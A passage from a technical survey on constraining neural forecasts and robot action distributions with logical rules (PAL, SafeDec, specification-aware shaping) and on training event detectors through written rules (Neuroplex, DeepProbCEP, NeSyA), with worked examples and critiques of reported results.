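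Suppose the forecast for a person's position is a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and there is a wall at 1. The distribution puts 15.9% of its probability beyond the wall. Projection, the correction used for single forecasts, would move every sample from beyond the wall back to the wall. All samples would then be permitted, but 15.9% would be at exactly 1, which would imply that the person often stands against the wall.

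Truncation instead sets the probability beyond the wall to zero and divides the rest by 0.841, the share on the permitted side, so the total is 1 again. Every permitted position becomes 1.19 times as likely as before. In probability theory, this is called conditioning on the rule being satisfied.

| | Original | Projected | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the wall | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly at the wall | 0% | 15.9% | 0% |
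| Below 0 | 50% | 50% | 59.4% |
| Mean | 0 | −0.08 | −0.29 |

When the forecast is normally distributed and the rule is a linear equation, a short formula can condition the forecast on the rule. *Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling* (2026) builds this formula into a network. Suppose a network forecasts flows of 70 and 40 vehicles with independent standard deviations of 3 and 1, and the total must be 100. The formula divides the excess of ten vehicles in proportion to the variances, taking nine from the first flow and one from the second, which gives 61 and 39. The correction in the Sacramento traffic study would take five from each.

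Inequalities are harder. The number to divide by is then an integral over the permitted region, which may have a complicated shape.

### Why the average runs through the obstacle

Suppose people walk towards a pillar 2 m wide, and half of them pass 2 m to the left of its centre and half 2 m to the right. A network that must forecast one position and is trained on squared error will forecast the centre of the pillar. The squared error is then always 4 m², whereas a forecast of 2 m to the right has an error of 0 half the time and 16 m² the other half, or 8 m² on average. *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction For Autonomous Driving Applications* (2019) describes the same effect for cars that could make either of two manoeuvres. *Multiple Future Prediction Leveraging Synthetic Trajectories* (2020) points out that producing several forecasts does not help if training compares all of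 them with the same recorded path.

The average cannot leave a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. An empty room with four walls is convex, but adding a pillar makes it non-convex. If the average falls inside the pillar, projecting it out would put it at the pillar's edge, where nobody in the example walks.

Even after truncation removes all probability inside the pillar, a forecast with one peak on each side can still have its mean there. A program that uses such a forecast should therefore work with samples, the most likely positions, or the probabilities of whole areas rather than the mean.

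Some methods for constrained distributions do not yet handle obstacles. For example, *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) handles linear constraints and nonlinear conservation laws but leaves general non-convex inequalities to future work.

### Exact probabilities around obstacles

Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, present a final network layer for non-convex regions, called PAL. The user describes the region with linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". In their example, a triangular obstacle stands in a square room whose coordinates x and y run from −1 to 1. A permitted position is inside the square and also satisfies

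y < −0.5 or y > 2x + 0.5 or y > −2x + 0.5

which means that it lies beyond at least one side of the triangle.

The network outputs the coefficients of one or more polynomials. The layer squares the polynomials so that the density is never negative, sets it to zero outside the region, and divides by its integral over the region. For the pillar, suppose the person's position y can be between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and the density is proportional to (a + by)² = a² + 2aby + b²y². Over the permitted region, the integral of 1 is 2, the integral of y is 0, and the integral of y² is 14/3. The layer therefore divides by

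2a² + (14/3)b²

If the network outputs a = 1 and b = 0, each side gets 50% of the probability. If it outputs a = 1 and b = 1, the right side gets 95%. The pillar gets 0% for any output.

The three integrals depend only on the region, so the program calculates them once, before training, and reuses them for every forecast. Training then raises the density at the recorded positions, with exact derivatives. In two or more dimensions, Kurscheidt and colleagues' integration program, GASP!, works as follows:

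1. It splits the permitted region into convex pieces that do not overlap.
2. It divides each piece into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
3. It evaluates each term of the polynomial at fixed points in every simplex and adds up the results with fixed weights. For polynomials up to a chosen degree, this sum equals the integral exactly.

On a star-shaped region with 17 points, GASP! took 19 seconds, while a program that integrates symbolically took 6 hours and 20 minutes.

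Even if the integral were slightly wrong, the forecast would still assign zero probability everywhere outside the permitted region, including the pillar. However, the probabilities inside the region would not add up to 1, and training would use slightly wrong derivatives.

### Why PAL forecasts positions instead of paths

An STL rule with linear conditions, applied to a fixed number of readings, is also a combination of linear inequalities, as in STLnet's lists of alternatives. So PAL could in principle forecast a whole trace that obeys such a rule. But each reading adds at least one dimension to the integral, which would have five dimensions for the water tank's five levels and 24 for a path of 12 positions on a map.

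The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. For a convex piece with m inequalities, Kurscheidt and colleagues' bound on the number of simplices is proportional to m in two dimensions and to m¹⁴⁴ in 24 dimensions. The bound describes the worst case, but they tested trajectory forecasts only for single positions in two dimensions.

The region must also be bounded and the rules linear, so a round pillar has to be approximated by a polygon. A conservation law such as "the two flows add up to 100" permits only points on a line, which has no area, so the integral over the permitted region is zero and the layer cannot divide by it. The designer would first have to remove one flow and calculate it from the other.

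### Pedestrians and cyclists on a campus

The main test used the Stanford Drone Dataset, aerial video of people and vehicles on a university campus. In two scenes, Kurscheidt and colleagues marked the areas where nobody could walk or drive. One scene had 415 usable trajectories and the other began with only 119.

The first test was to fit one distribution to all positions in a scene, without a neural network. The score is the average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the density at each true position), and higher is better. In the first scene, the best version of PAL scored −2.94. An ordinary mixture of 100 normal distributions scored −2.92 but put 1.2% of its probability in forbidden areas. Removing that 1.2% and rescaling the rest would have raised the mixture's score slightly, so this task gives no evidence that PAL is more accurate.

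In the second task, a network received five past positions and forecast where the person or vehicle would be later. The table shows the best-scoring version of each method. DeepSeaProbLog, an earlier neurosymbolic system, here used a single normal distribution and a penalty for probability in forbidden areas.

| Method | Scene 1: log-likelihood | In forbidden areas | Scene 2: log-likelihood | In forbidden areas |
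|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | −2.09 | 0% | −2.09 | 0% |
| Normal mixture | −2.64 | 21% | −2.40 | 16% |
| DeepSeaProbLog | −3.86 | 58% | −3.61 | 36% |

Here PAL was clearly better. Its advantage of 0.55 over the mixture in the first scene means the density at the true position was typically about 1.7 times as high. Truncating the mixture after training would have closed at least 0.24 of this gap. The tables omit that simple baseline, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires training with the constraint.

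The forecast also covers all later positions on the trajectory together, with extra weight on the near future, and does not specify when the person will be at each one. It can therefore give the probability that a randomly chosen later position is on a crossing. An STL rule or a complex event would require the probability that the person will reach the crossing within a set time, such as ten seconds, which the forecast cannot give.

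### Changing a robot's action probabilities

Distributions over a few separate choices are much easier to normalise, because the integral becomes a short sum. A robotics foundation model is a large pretrained network that receives camera images and an instruction such as "find a laptop". Those in this section output a probability for each of a few actions, such as moving 20 cm forward or turning 30 degrees.

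The hard version of *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) removes every action whose predicted next position would break an STL rule. The soft version makes such actions less likely but still possible. With the SPOC model and a rule to avoid certain areas, the hard version raised the satisfaction rate from 72% to 100%, while success at the robot's main task fell from 82.5% to 72.5%. The soft version reached 93% satisfaction and 76% success.

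Looking one step ahead is enough for "never enter the bedroom" but not for "reach the charger within 60 steps". No single step away from the charger breaks the second rule until it is too late to get there. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, therefore use a second controller, trained only to satisfy the STL rule. At each step, their program does the following:

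1. For each possible action, it simulates taking that action and then following the second controller until the rule's time window ends.
2. It calculates the robustness of the complete trace, including the part the robot has already travelled. If the robustness is not positive, the action's probability becomes zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum and draws the next action from them.

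Suppose the model gives 60% to moving forward, 10% to moving back, 20% to turning left and 10% to turning right. If only the two turns leave enough time to reach the charger, their probabilities become 67% and 33%. This is also truncation, which Yüksel and Aksaray derive as the smallest change to the model's distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that gives the rejected actions zero probability.

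The robot follows the second controller if every action fails the test or if it finishes its main task before satisfying the rule. Once the robot has satisfied the rule, the foundation model runs unmodified.

### What the guarantee assumes

Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot's trace obeys the rule if the robot moves exactly as the simulation predicts and the second controller can satisfy the rule from the starting position. The second controller's own first action then passes the test, so at least one action remains. Any action that passes leads to a state from which the second controller can still satisfy the rule, so the same argument applies at the next step. The method also assumes that the floor plan is correct and that nothing else in the building moves.

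The guarantee covers deadlines and sequences, which SafeDec's one-step check cannot cover. In one demonstration, the robot had to check the stove before docking at its charger, stay docked for ten steps, and keep out of the bathroom.

The main experiment gave three foundation models the instruction "find a laptop". The rule required the robot to visit three places within 180 steps and stay out of two forbidden areas. Yüksel and Aksaray trained the second controller in two ways, called funnel and TGPO, and ran each combination of model and training method 200 times in a simulated house. The robot followed the rule in every run with all six combinations, and in none with the unmodified models. The table shows how often the robot found the laptop.

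| | SPOC | PoliFormer | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| With the funnel controller | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99% |
| With the TGPO controller | 59% | 85% | 95.5% |

The choice of second controller matters because an action fails if that controller cannot complete the rule afterwards, even if another could. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that TGPO left fewer actions to choose from. They did not test a robot that moves differently from the simulation, and they report no computing times. They also did not compare their method with a simpler plan in which the second controller satisfies the rule before the foundation model looks for the laptop.

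### Filtering steps is different from conditioning on the whole path

Removing bad actions one at a time produces a different distribution from removing whole bad paths. Suppose a model chooses between two doors with equal probability. Without a filter, it would then obey the rule 10% of the time after the first door and 90% of the time after the second. Removing the paths that break the rule would lower the first door's probability to 10%. A step-by-step filter keeps it at 50%, because a permitted continuation exists behind each door. Half the time, the robot therefore goes through the first door and has to follow a route that the model would rarely have taken, which may be one reason success at the main task falls.

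Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, derive the exact correction for tasks that the robot must complete safely. The simplest form of the correction multiplies each action's probability by the chance that the unmodified model would go on to finish safely. Calculating that chance would require simulating many futures at every step, so they replace it with a rough score, which gives no guarantee, and intervene only at certain moments, such as when the robot is about to repeat a failed move. In six simulated settings, this method lowered the count of unsafe events by 2% to 58%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified model's. A decoder based on SafeDec's soft version lowered the count further in every setting, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points.

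### When the permitted region is wrong

Suppose the wall at 1 has an open door, and the network correctly predicts that the person will walk through to about 3, with a standard deviation of 1. Truncation leaves a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.34. The forecast then gives the true position a probability of zero and looks more certain than before.

If the map wrongly excludes a position, the layer gives it zero probability, and further evidence cannot raise that probability because updating only multiplies it. Training also fails, because a single recorded position outside the permitted region has a log probability of minus infinity, which makes the loss infinite. PAL's average scores on the campus data are finite, so every test position must have been inside the permitted region. The experiment therefore tests the layer only with a correct map.

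Real maps contain mistakes. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021) found that just under 1% of predictions on the original data left the road, and that most of these came from errors in the map of drivable areas. A layer like PAL would have changed those forecasts to fit the faulty map. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated cars behaved erratically when they started in parking lots that were missing from the map.

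*Map matching when the map is wrong* (Murphy, Pao and Yuen, 2018) describes a remedy from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Standard software assigns a vehicle's GPS readings to roads on a map, so a missing road can produce a long detour that never happened. The remedy adds a second model in which the vehicle can move anywhere, and weights the two models by how well they explain the readings. Suppose the second model starts with a weight of 1%, and each new reading is ten times as likely under it. Its weight rises to 50% after two readings and 91% after three. If its weight started at zero, it would stay there. Places where the second model often outweighs the first also reveal errors in the map. The drawback is that forecasts can again put a little probability outside the permitted region.

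The constraint rules out any event that violates it, just as the balanced traffic forecasts could not show a crash. If the designer marked a railway track as forbidden, a forecaster with PAL will give a 0% risk of a pedestrian walking onto it, even just before one does. The polynomial's values outside the permitted region, which the layer cuts off, cannot serve as a warning either, because training never checks them. A designer could limit the hard constraint to what is physically impossible, such as walking through a wall, and leave out what is only prohibited.

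Setting the probability of a robot's own action to zero is a decision rather than a belief about the world, so prohibitions are suitable rules, but mistakes in the map or the motion model still matter. If a door on the only route to the charger is shut, Yüksel and Aksaray's program may keep allowing actions that rely on that route until the deadline can no longer be met. Kapoor and colleagues give a similar reason for their soft version. An action that looks slightly unsafe under an inaccurate motion model may actually be safe, and a small remaining probability keeps it available. When they added random errors of about 1 cm per step and 1 degree per turn, the satisfaction rates of both versions fell only slightly.

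## Event detectors trained through logical rules

An event detector needs people to label what happened, whereas a forecaster can learn from any recording by checking its forecasts against later readings. Labelling every atomic event takes far more work than labelling only the complex event. For a hospital hygiene rule, someone would have to label each minute of a nurse's shift instead of noting the few violations. Several research groups have therefore trained networks to recognise atomic events from complex-event labels alone, using the written rule to connect the two.

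An ordinary rule engine outputs only yes or no, which makes it hard to train a neural network through it. A small change in the network's output usually leaves the result unchanged, so the derivative is zero and provides no training signal. Training therefore requires a form of the rule that has a useful gradient.

### How one label trains two recognisers

Suppose a network processes audio from a street microphone and assigns a probability of 0.8 to a gunshot in one window and 0.5 to a siren in the next. If the two are independent, the complex event "a gunshot followed by a siren" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

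If the label is positive, meaning the event happened, the usual loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Its derivative is −1/0.8 = −1.25 with respect to the gunshot probability and −1/0.5 = −2 with respect to the siren probability, so training raises both. If the label is negative, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The derivatives are then 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33, so training lowers both probabilities. The table shows one training step with a step size of 1, applied to the raw scores that a logistic function turns into probabilities.

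| | Gunshot | Siren | Complex event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| After the label "happened" | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| After the label "did not happen" | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The siren's probability changes more in both cases because the network was less sure of the siren. But a negative label does not show which sound was missing. If there was a siren and no gunshot, this step moves the siren's probability in the wrong direction, and only other recordings can correct it.

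Longer windows add a second difficulty, because realistic rules can be satisfied in many overlapping ways. If the siren has a probability of 0.5 in each of the next two windows, adding 0.4 and 0.4 gives 0.8, which counts the case of two sirens twice. The correct probability is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6.

### Neuroplex: a neural copy of the rule engine

Xing, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroplex*, avoid this calculation by training a second network to imitate the rule engine. The method has four steps:

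1. The user writes the rule as a finite-state machine, which handles the order of events, plus logical conditions on times and places.
2. A program generates random sequences of atomic events, and the rule engine counts the complex events in each. A small LSTM learns to reproduce these counts. This step needs no sensor data and no human labels.
3. The program freezes the LSTM and connects it to the output of the perception network, which reads the sensor data. Errors on the human labels now pass back through the LSTM and change only the perception network.
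4. In use, the original rule engine replaces the LSTM.

Training adds a semantic loss that pushes the perception network to choose one atomic event at a time. With ten classes, the semantic loss is about 0.95 when all classes are equally likely and zero when the network is certain of one.

Xing and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, all with complex events assembled from short clips. The first used MNIST images of handwritten digits as atomic events, and a complex event was a sequence of two or three digits within a window of ten. The second used household sounds, with complex events such as cooking, then eating, then washing up. The third used accelerometer data from eight nurses, with complex events that were violations, such as changing a diaper and later taking blood.

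| Data | Complex events: Neuroplex | Same network without rules | Atomic events: Neuroplex | Trained on atomic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.4% | 70.0% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Household sounds | 92.5% | 89.5% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| Nursing | 100% | 93.7% | 77.6% | 80% |

The last two columns show the most impressive result. The perception network trained without atomic labels came within three percentage points of one trained with them.

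The 100% for nursing is surprisingly high next to the 77.6% for the individual activities, but it seems to describe recordings that the network had already seen. Xing and colleagues assembled the sequences from the training recordings and kept the held-out recordings for testing the individual activities. Even a poor detector can also score high accuracy when most complex events are absent most of the time. On the same data, a network whose outputs mostly rounded to zero still scored 78.8%.

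Xing and colleagues state in their abstract that Neuroplex needs 100 times fewer annotations and learns four times faster. The closest evidence for the first figure is a test in which Neuroplex passed 90% accuracy with 20 training sequences, while a three-dimensional convolutional network (C3D) needed more than 10,000 to pass 85%. That is a factor of about 500, but they had simplified the task so that the other networks could learn it, using windows of three images and only three kinds of digit. For the second figure, they show that Neuroplex learned fastest on the main digit task, but do not explain which comparison gives a factor of four.

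### DeepProbCEP: rules that calculate with probabilities

The LSTM may not copy the rules perfectly, and an error in the copy gives the perception network a wrong training signal. *DeepProbCEP*, by a partly overlapping team (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2023), therefore keeps the rules themselves in the training loop. The user writes them in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. For example, a rule can define a machine as overheating if two high temperature readings occur within five time steps with no low reading between them.

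The perception network outputs the probability of each atomic event. The program DeepProbLog then turns the rule into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed series of additions and multiplications that gives the probability of the complex event. The circuit handles overlapping cases correctly, so the example with two possible sirens gives 0.6. It also has exact derivatives, which are used to train the perception network.

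Because the rules stay separate from the network, the user can replace them without further training. Roig Vilamala and colleagues trained the system to find repeated digits within a window of five, and it reached 97.5% accuracy. When they switched to eight new rules, such as "a 0 followed by a 1 with no 9 in between", and a window of ten, accuracy was 96.3%.

The exact calculation is slow. With a window of 15, DeepProbCEP processed 4.4 training examples a second, while Neuroplex processed 111. Across all window lengths, Neuroplex was about 15 to 25 times faster. The 2020 paper reported a gap of four orders of magnitude in a preliminary test of DeepProbLog. DeepProbLog rebuilds its circuits for every example in every round of training. Storing the circuits made training up to four times faster, but the larger datasets did not fit in memory.

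### Few labels and wrong labels

The main test of sparse data used the repeated digits, with a separate complex event for each digit, such as "repeated 3". With 5,000 training examples, DeepProbCEP's accuracy ranged from 99.3% for a window of two to 96.2% for a window of 15. Even with 100 examples, it could beat an LSTM and a C3D network trained on 400,000. Neuroplex did about as well as DeepProbCEP with windows of 10 and 15, but with five or fewer it usually recognised no more than about half the digits. Roig Vilamala and colleagues note that Neuroplex's design had hardly been tested on such short windows and might need tuning.

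This task is easier than most because the labels often identify the latest digit. The label "repeated 3", for example, means that the latest image shows a 3. Roig Vilamala and colleagues balanced the training data, so 90 of the 100 examples had such a label. Complex events are much rarer in a real stream.

They use "adversarial" to describe training data with wrong labels. They changed the labels of 0% to 100% of the complex events in datasets of 2,500 examples and tested on correctly labeled data.

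- Random changes had little effect until almost all the labels were wrong. This makes sense, because with 80% noise the correct label still appears 20% of the time, while each of the nine wrong ones appears about 9% of the time.
- When every event had one fixed wrong label, performance was still fairly good at 20% noise but fell quickly after that. Above 50%, the wrong label is the more common one, and the network learned it.
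- When only one event had wrong labels, overall accuracy hardly changed, but at high noise levels the system missed nearly every case of that event. An average over all events would hide such an attack.

These tests covered only DeepProbCEP, so they do not show whether its rules made it more robust than other detectors. They also included no false sensor readings during use.

Recorded street sounds were much harder for DeepProbCEP than digits. After training on 1,000 examples, it recognised about two thirds of the individual sounds. Its accuracy on complex events fell from 86.6% with a window of two to 64.0% with a window of five. If the ten kinds of sound were equally common in the test data, a detector that never reported anything would have scored about 90% and 66% at those window sizes. DeepProbCEP would have found events that this detector missed, but accuracy alone does not show how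 many.

### Probabilities for the states of a machine

*NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) speeds up the exact calculation with a finite-state machine. It keeps a probability for each state and updates it at every step, instead of considering every possible sequence. For the gunshot and the two possible sirens, it needs only three probabilities.

| After window | Waiting | Gunshot heard | Event complete |
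|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gunshot 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 (siren 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 (siren 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The result is again 0.6. Each siren moves half of the probability in the middle column to the last column, and no probability is counted twice.

The steps between states can have logical conditions. In one test, a car must not go fast if the driver was tired or the road was blocked a moment earlier. If "tired" has a probability of 0.8 and "blocked" 0.3, the condition "tired or blocked" has a probability of 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. NeSyA compiles each condition into a circuit once and reuses that circuit throughout training.

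With 30 images per sequence and the most complex of three rules, NeSyA took 0.08 seconds per training update, while DeepStochLog, another system based on probabilistic logic, took about 30 seconds. For a single sequence of 15 images under the simplest rule, NeSyA took 0.02 seconds and DeepProbLog took 140 seconds. All three systems calculate the same probabilities, so their accuracy is the same.

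Manginas and colleagues also tested NeSyA on surveillance video, where it had to recognise when two people were meeting or moving together. Its F1 score averaged 0.85, but with only three test videos, the results varied widely between runs. The finite-state machine had also generated the labels, so the rule was guaranteed to match them.

### Degrees of truth instead of probabilities

Andreoni and colleagues use degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead of a finite-state machine, so a graphics processor can evaluate a rule on many sequences at once.

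Such systems are called fuzzy logic, and they can define "and" and "or" in several ways. Andreoni and colleagues compared three of these definitions. Their networks received three parallel streams of images and had to learn what the images showed. The only label was whether the whole sequence obeyed a rule such as "if A appears in one stream, B must eventually follow in another". The lower rows of the table show averages over four test settings, with ten runs each.

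| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | the smaller | A × B | A + B − 1, but at least 0 |
| A or B | the larger | A + B − A × B | A + B, but at most 1 |
| Gunshot (0.8) and siren (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gunshot, then a siren in either of two windows | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Images recognised, 2 classes | 99.9% | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| Images recognised, 8 classes | 19.9% | 89.2% | 37.6% |
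| Sequences judged correctly, 8 classes | 86.2% | 96.0% | 87.7% |

Most of the difference comes from the gradients. Gödel's version uses the minimum and maximum, so only one image in the sequence gets a training signal, a weakness it shares with exact STL robustness. With Łukasiewicz's version, an "always" over ten steps has a gradient only if the average degree of truth is above 0.9, which is rare early in training. The product version gives nearly every image a signal.

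The product does not always equal the exact probability, though. Both methods give 0.6 for "gunshot, and a siren in window 2 or 3". The equivalent rule "gunshot and siren in window 2, or gunshot and siren in window 3" still has an exact probability of 0.6, but the product gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.64 because it treats the two halves as independent although they share a gunshot. Andreoni and colleagues prove that, of the three versions, only Gödel's, which trained worst, keeps all the standard equivalences between temporal operators.

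The product version is the one that matched NeSyA in accuracy and scaled better, in tests with sequences of up to 200 steps.

### Overtaking vehicles in Oxford

Most of these tests used artificial sequences. Boura and Katzouris, in *Neuro-symbolic Complex Event Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025), applied NeSyA to real driving. The ROAD dataset contains videos filmed from a car in Oxford, with labels for what each road user is doing and where. It has only 30 overtakes. Boura and Katzouris cut these into 92 sequences of at most ten frames and added about 2,000 sequences that begin like an overtake but don't become one. They then excluded overtakes involving the filming car.

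Nobody had a written definition of overtaking, so a program learned a four-state machine from the dataset's labels. Given the true actions and locations, this machine reached an F1 score of 0.87. This score is probably optimistic, because Boura and Katzouris chose the machine for its performance on the test set.

Two networks, one for actions and one for locations, learned from video in which only the overtakes were labelled. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.55, compared with 0.15 for a purely neural detector and 0.13 for random guessing.

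To find out what the networks had learned, Boura and Katzouris trained a version until it recognised the overtakes in its training data with an F1 score of 0.99. On the same data, its scores for the atomic labels were about 0.3 for "moving away", "moving towards" and "stopped", and 0 for "vehicle lane" and "junction". The networks' outputs led the machine to the right final state but did not represent what their labels described.

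Training the two networks on the atomic labels before adding the machine was worse still, with an F1 score of 0 for overtakes. Errors in a few decisive labels were enough to cause this. When Boura and Katzouris supplied the true action of the first vehicle and the true location of the second, the score rose to 0.81. Supplying the true locations of both vehicles raised it only to 0.01.

### Correct events from wrong atomic labels

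DeepProbCEP always derives the complex event from the atomic events it recognises, as does Neuroplex once the rule engine has replaced its neural copy, so a misread sensor still leads to a wrong conclusion. The street-sound network recognised about two thirds of sounds correctly. If its errors are independent, it gets both sounds in a pair right only about 45% of the time.

The overtaking networks illustrate a different failure, called a reasoning shortcut, in which the complex event is right but the atomic labels are wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that this can happen even with a correct, complete rule and noise-free data. More training does not help if the wrong labels already fit every example. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) shows that the problem affects any method that optimises only the accuracy of the final label, including DeepProbLog.

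Suppose the microphone also picks up car horns, and no training recording has a horn followed by a siren. A network can then label every horn as a gunshot and still make no mistakes on the complex event during training. In use, the first horn followed by a siren triggers a false alarm. If the training data did include that combination, labeled "did not happen", mistaking the horn for a gunshot would cause an error during training.

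Some rules allow shortcuts no matter what data the network is trained on. If the complex event is "a gunshot or a siren", a network that swaps the two sounds still always detects the event correctly. It fails only when someone reuses it for a rule that treats the sounds differently, such as calling the police for one and an ambulance for the other. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) reports this kind of failure in networks that had learned digits from sums and then had to multiply them. DeepProbCEP's change of rules succeeded because its network had learned the digits correctly.

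The shortcut can be simpler when a rule is a constraint rather than the definition of a labelled event. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes networks that satisfy "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. For example, a network trained on "every gunshot is followed by a siren" could satisfy the rule by never detecting a gunshot.

A network can classify complex events accurately while recognising atomic events poorly. Neuroplex trained without the semantic loss scored 96.0% on complex events in the digit test but recognised only 70.6% of the digits, compared with 98.9% when the loss was included. In Andreoni and colleagues' test with eight classes, the Gödel version classified 86.2% of sequences correctly but recognised only 19.9% of the images, though an uneven mix of labels may account for part of that gap.

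A designer can check for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents an algorithm that determines whether the constraints allow only one assignment of atomic labels. If they allow several, a second algorithm adds constraints until one remains. The check can take exponential time. In favourable cases, the number of atomic labels needed for the added constraints grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible assignments. For the street microphone, one labelled horn would be enough to rule out the shortcut.

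Labels for the atomic events may have to stay in the loss throughout training. Boura and Katzouris also started from networks that had already learned the atomic events, but these networks still learned a shortcut when trained on the overtakes alone.

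## Written rules against learned sequence models in event detection

Neuroplex and DeepProbCEP require someone to write the rule for each complex event. A network can instead learn the rule from labelled examples, which may also make the detector less sensitive to misread sensors. A research group at the University of California, Los Angeles compared the two approaches on motion and sound data in 2024, when written rules performed better, and again in 2025, when a learned model did.

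### 2024: the state machine wins

Han and Srivastava (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Neural and Neuro-symbolic Approaches*, tested detectors for a home-care robot that receives sound and the motion data of a person's smartwatch. They defined three complex events:

- Restroom: the person uses the restroom and goes on to something else without washing their hands, or walks away for more than a minute.
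- Meal: the person eats without having washed their hands in the previous two minutes.
- Brushing: the person brushes their teeth for less than two minutes, with pauses of up to ten seconds allowed.

Long recordings of such events are scarce, so a simulator generated random daily routines from nine activities and joined real five-second clips to match each routine. Each resulting trace lasted five minutes, or 60 windows. The networks were trained on 10,000 traces and tested on 1,000 others.

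All the detectors started from the same embeddings. Some networks learned the complex events directly from them. Others received only the output of a classifier, which assigned one of the nine activities to each window and classified 91% of test clips correctly. The neurosymbolic detector passed the same classifier's output to a handwritten finite-state machine for each event. The table gives precision (the share of alerts that were correct) and recall (the share of events found).

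| Detector | Restroom: precision / recall | Meal | Brushing | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier + state machine | 0.79 / 0.28 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Transformer | 0.02 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Classifier + transformer | 0.03 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 1.00 | 0.11 / 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Convolutional network | 0.19 / 0.54 | 0.25 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 0.94 | 0.26 |
| LSTM | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

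Han and Srivastava report that the state machine leads by 41% in average F1 score, which is the difference between 0.87 and 0.46. These averages include the class "no event", and the gap is wider for the three events alone.

The transformer and the convolutional network found most meal and brushing events but reported them at the wrong moments. The task allows one alert per event, and these networks tended to repeat the alert over many windows. A detector that raises ten alerts in a row for each event, one of them at the right time, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1 and an F1 score of 0.18. The F1 score understates how useful such a detector would be to someone who only needs to know that an event happened.

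The state machine missed 72% of the restroom events. Han and Srivastava suspect that the classifier confused activities such as washing and walking. One window misclassified as washing can make the machine treat dirty hands as clean. The brushing rule is less sensitive to such errors because it ignores interruptions of up to two windows.

### 2025: Mamba wins

Han and colleagues' 2025 comparison used the ten health-monitoring events from the first section, such as typing after a restroom visit without washing hands for 20 seconds. The training set again had 10,000 five-minute traces, and the test data came from a person not in the training set.

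The main addition was Mamba, a state-space model. Such a model carries a list of numbers of fixed length, its state, through the sequence. In simplified form, each step calculates

new state = keep × old state + admit × new input

and Mamba computes the factors "keep" and "admit" from the current input. For the handwashing rule, it could learn to set "keep" to 1 and "admit" to 0 while the person walks or sits. It would then still remember the restroom visit after a walk of any length, much as a finite-state machine does.

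Mamba had the highest F1 score, 0.92, and the LSTM came second. The classifier with state machines did worse than both. Han and colleagues also tested traces of 15 and 30 minutes, with the same patterns but longer activities and wider gaps. Mamba, trained only on five-minute traces, still did best, scoring 0.82 and 0.75. With 2,000 training traces instead of 10,000, its scores for the three lengths fell to 0.79, 0.68 and 0.55.

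### Why the ranking changed

The LSTM detected nothing in 2024 but came second in 2025, after the group had enlarged it, switched to a better optimiser and searched for suitable loss weights. The earlier networks had therefore probably trained badly rather than reached the limit of what such networks can learn, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The group also raised the number of events from three to ten and the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 95%, so the studies cannot show how much each change mattered.

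In both studies, finite-state machines generated the labels from the simulator's true activities. The 2025 detector used identical machines, so it would have scored 1.00 with a perfect classifier, and any shortfall came only from misread activities. This set-up favours the state machine, which makes Mamba's better performance more convincing. Neither study can show what happens when the written rule differs from what a hygiene inspector would call a violation.

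A correct rule can still perform worse than a learned network because it treats each classified activity as certain. Twenty seconds of handwashing fill four windows, and a single misclassified window resets the count. If the classifier is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it recognises all four windows is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Almost one in five people who wash for exactly 20 seconds would then trigger a false alert when they start typing. A network that receives the embeddings directly can use the partial evidence of washing in an uncertain window. In 2025, networks that received only the classifier's output performed worse than those that received the embeddings.

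Han and colleagues tried a state machine that uses the classifier's probabilities, but it improved results only slightly. Neither study trained the classifier through the rule, as Neuroplex and DeepProbCEP do, so the comparison omits the strongest use of written rules.

### NAROCE: learning the rules without sensors

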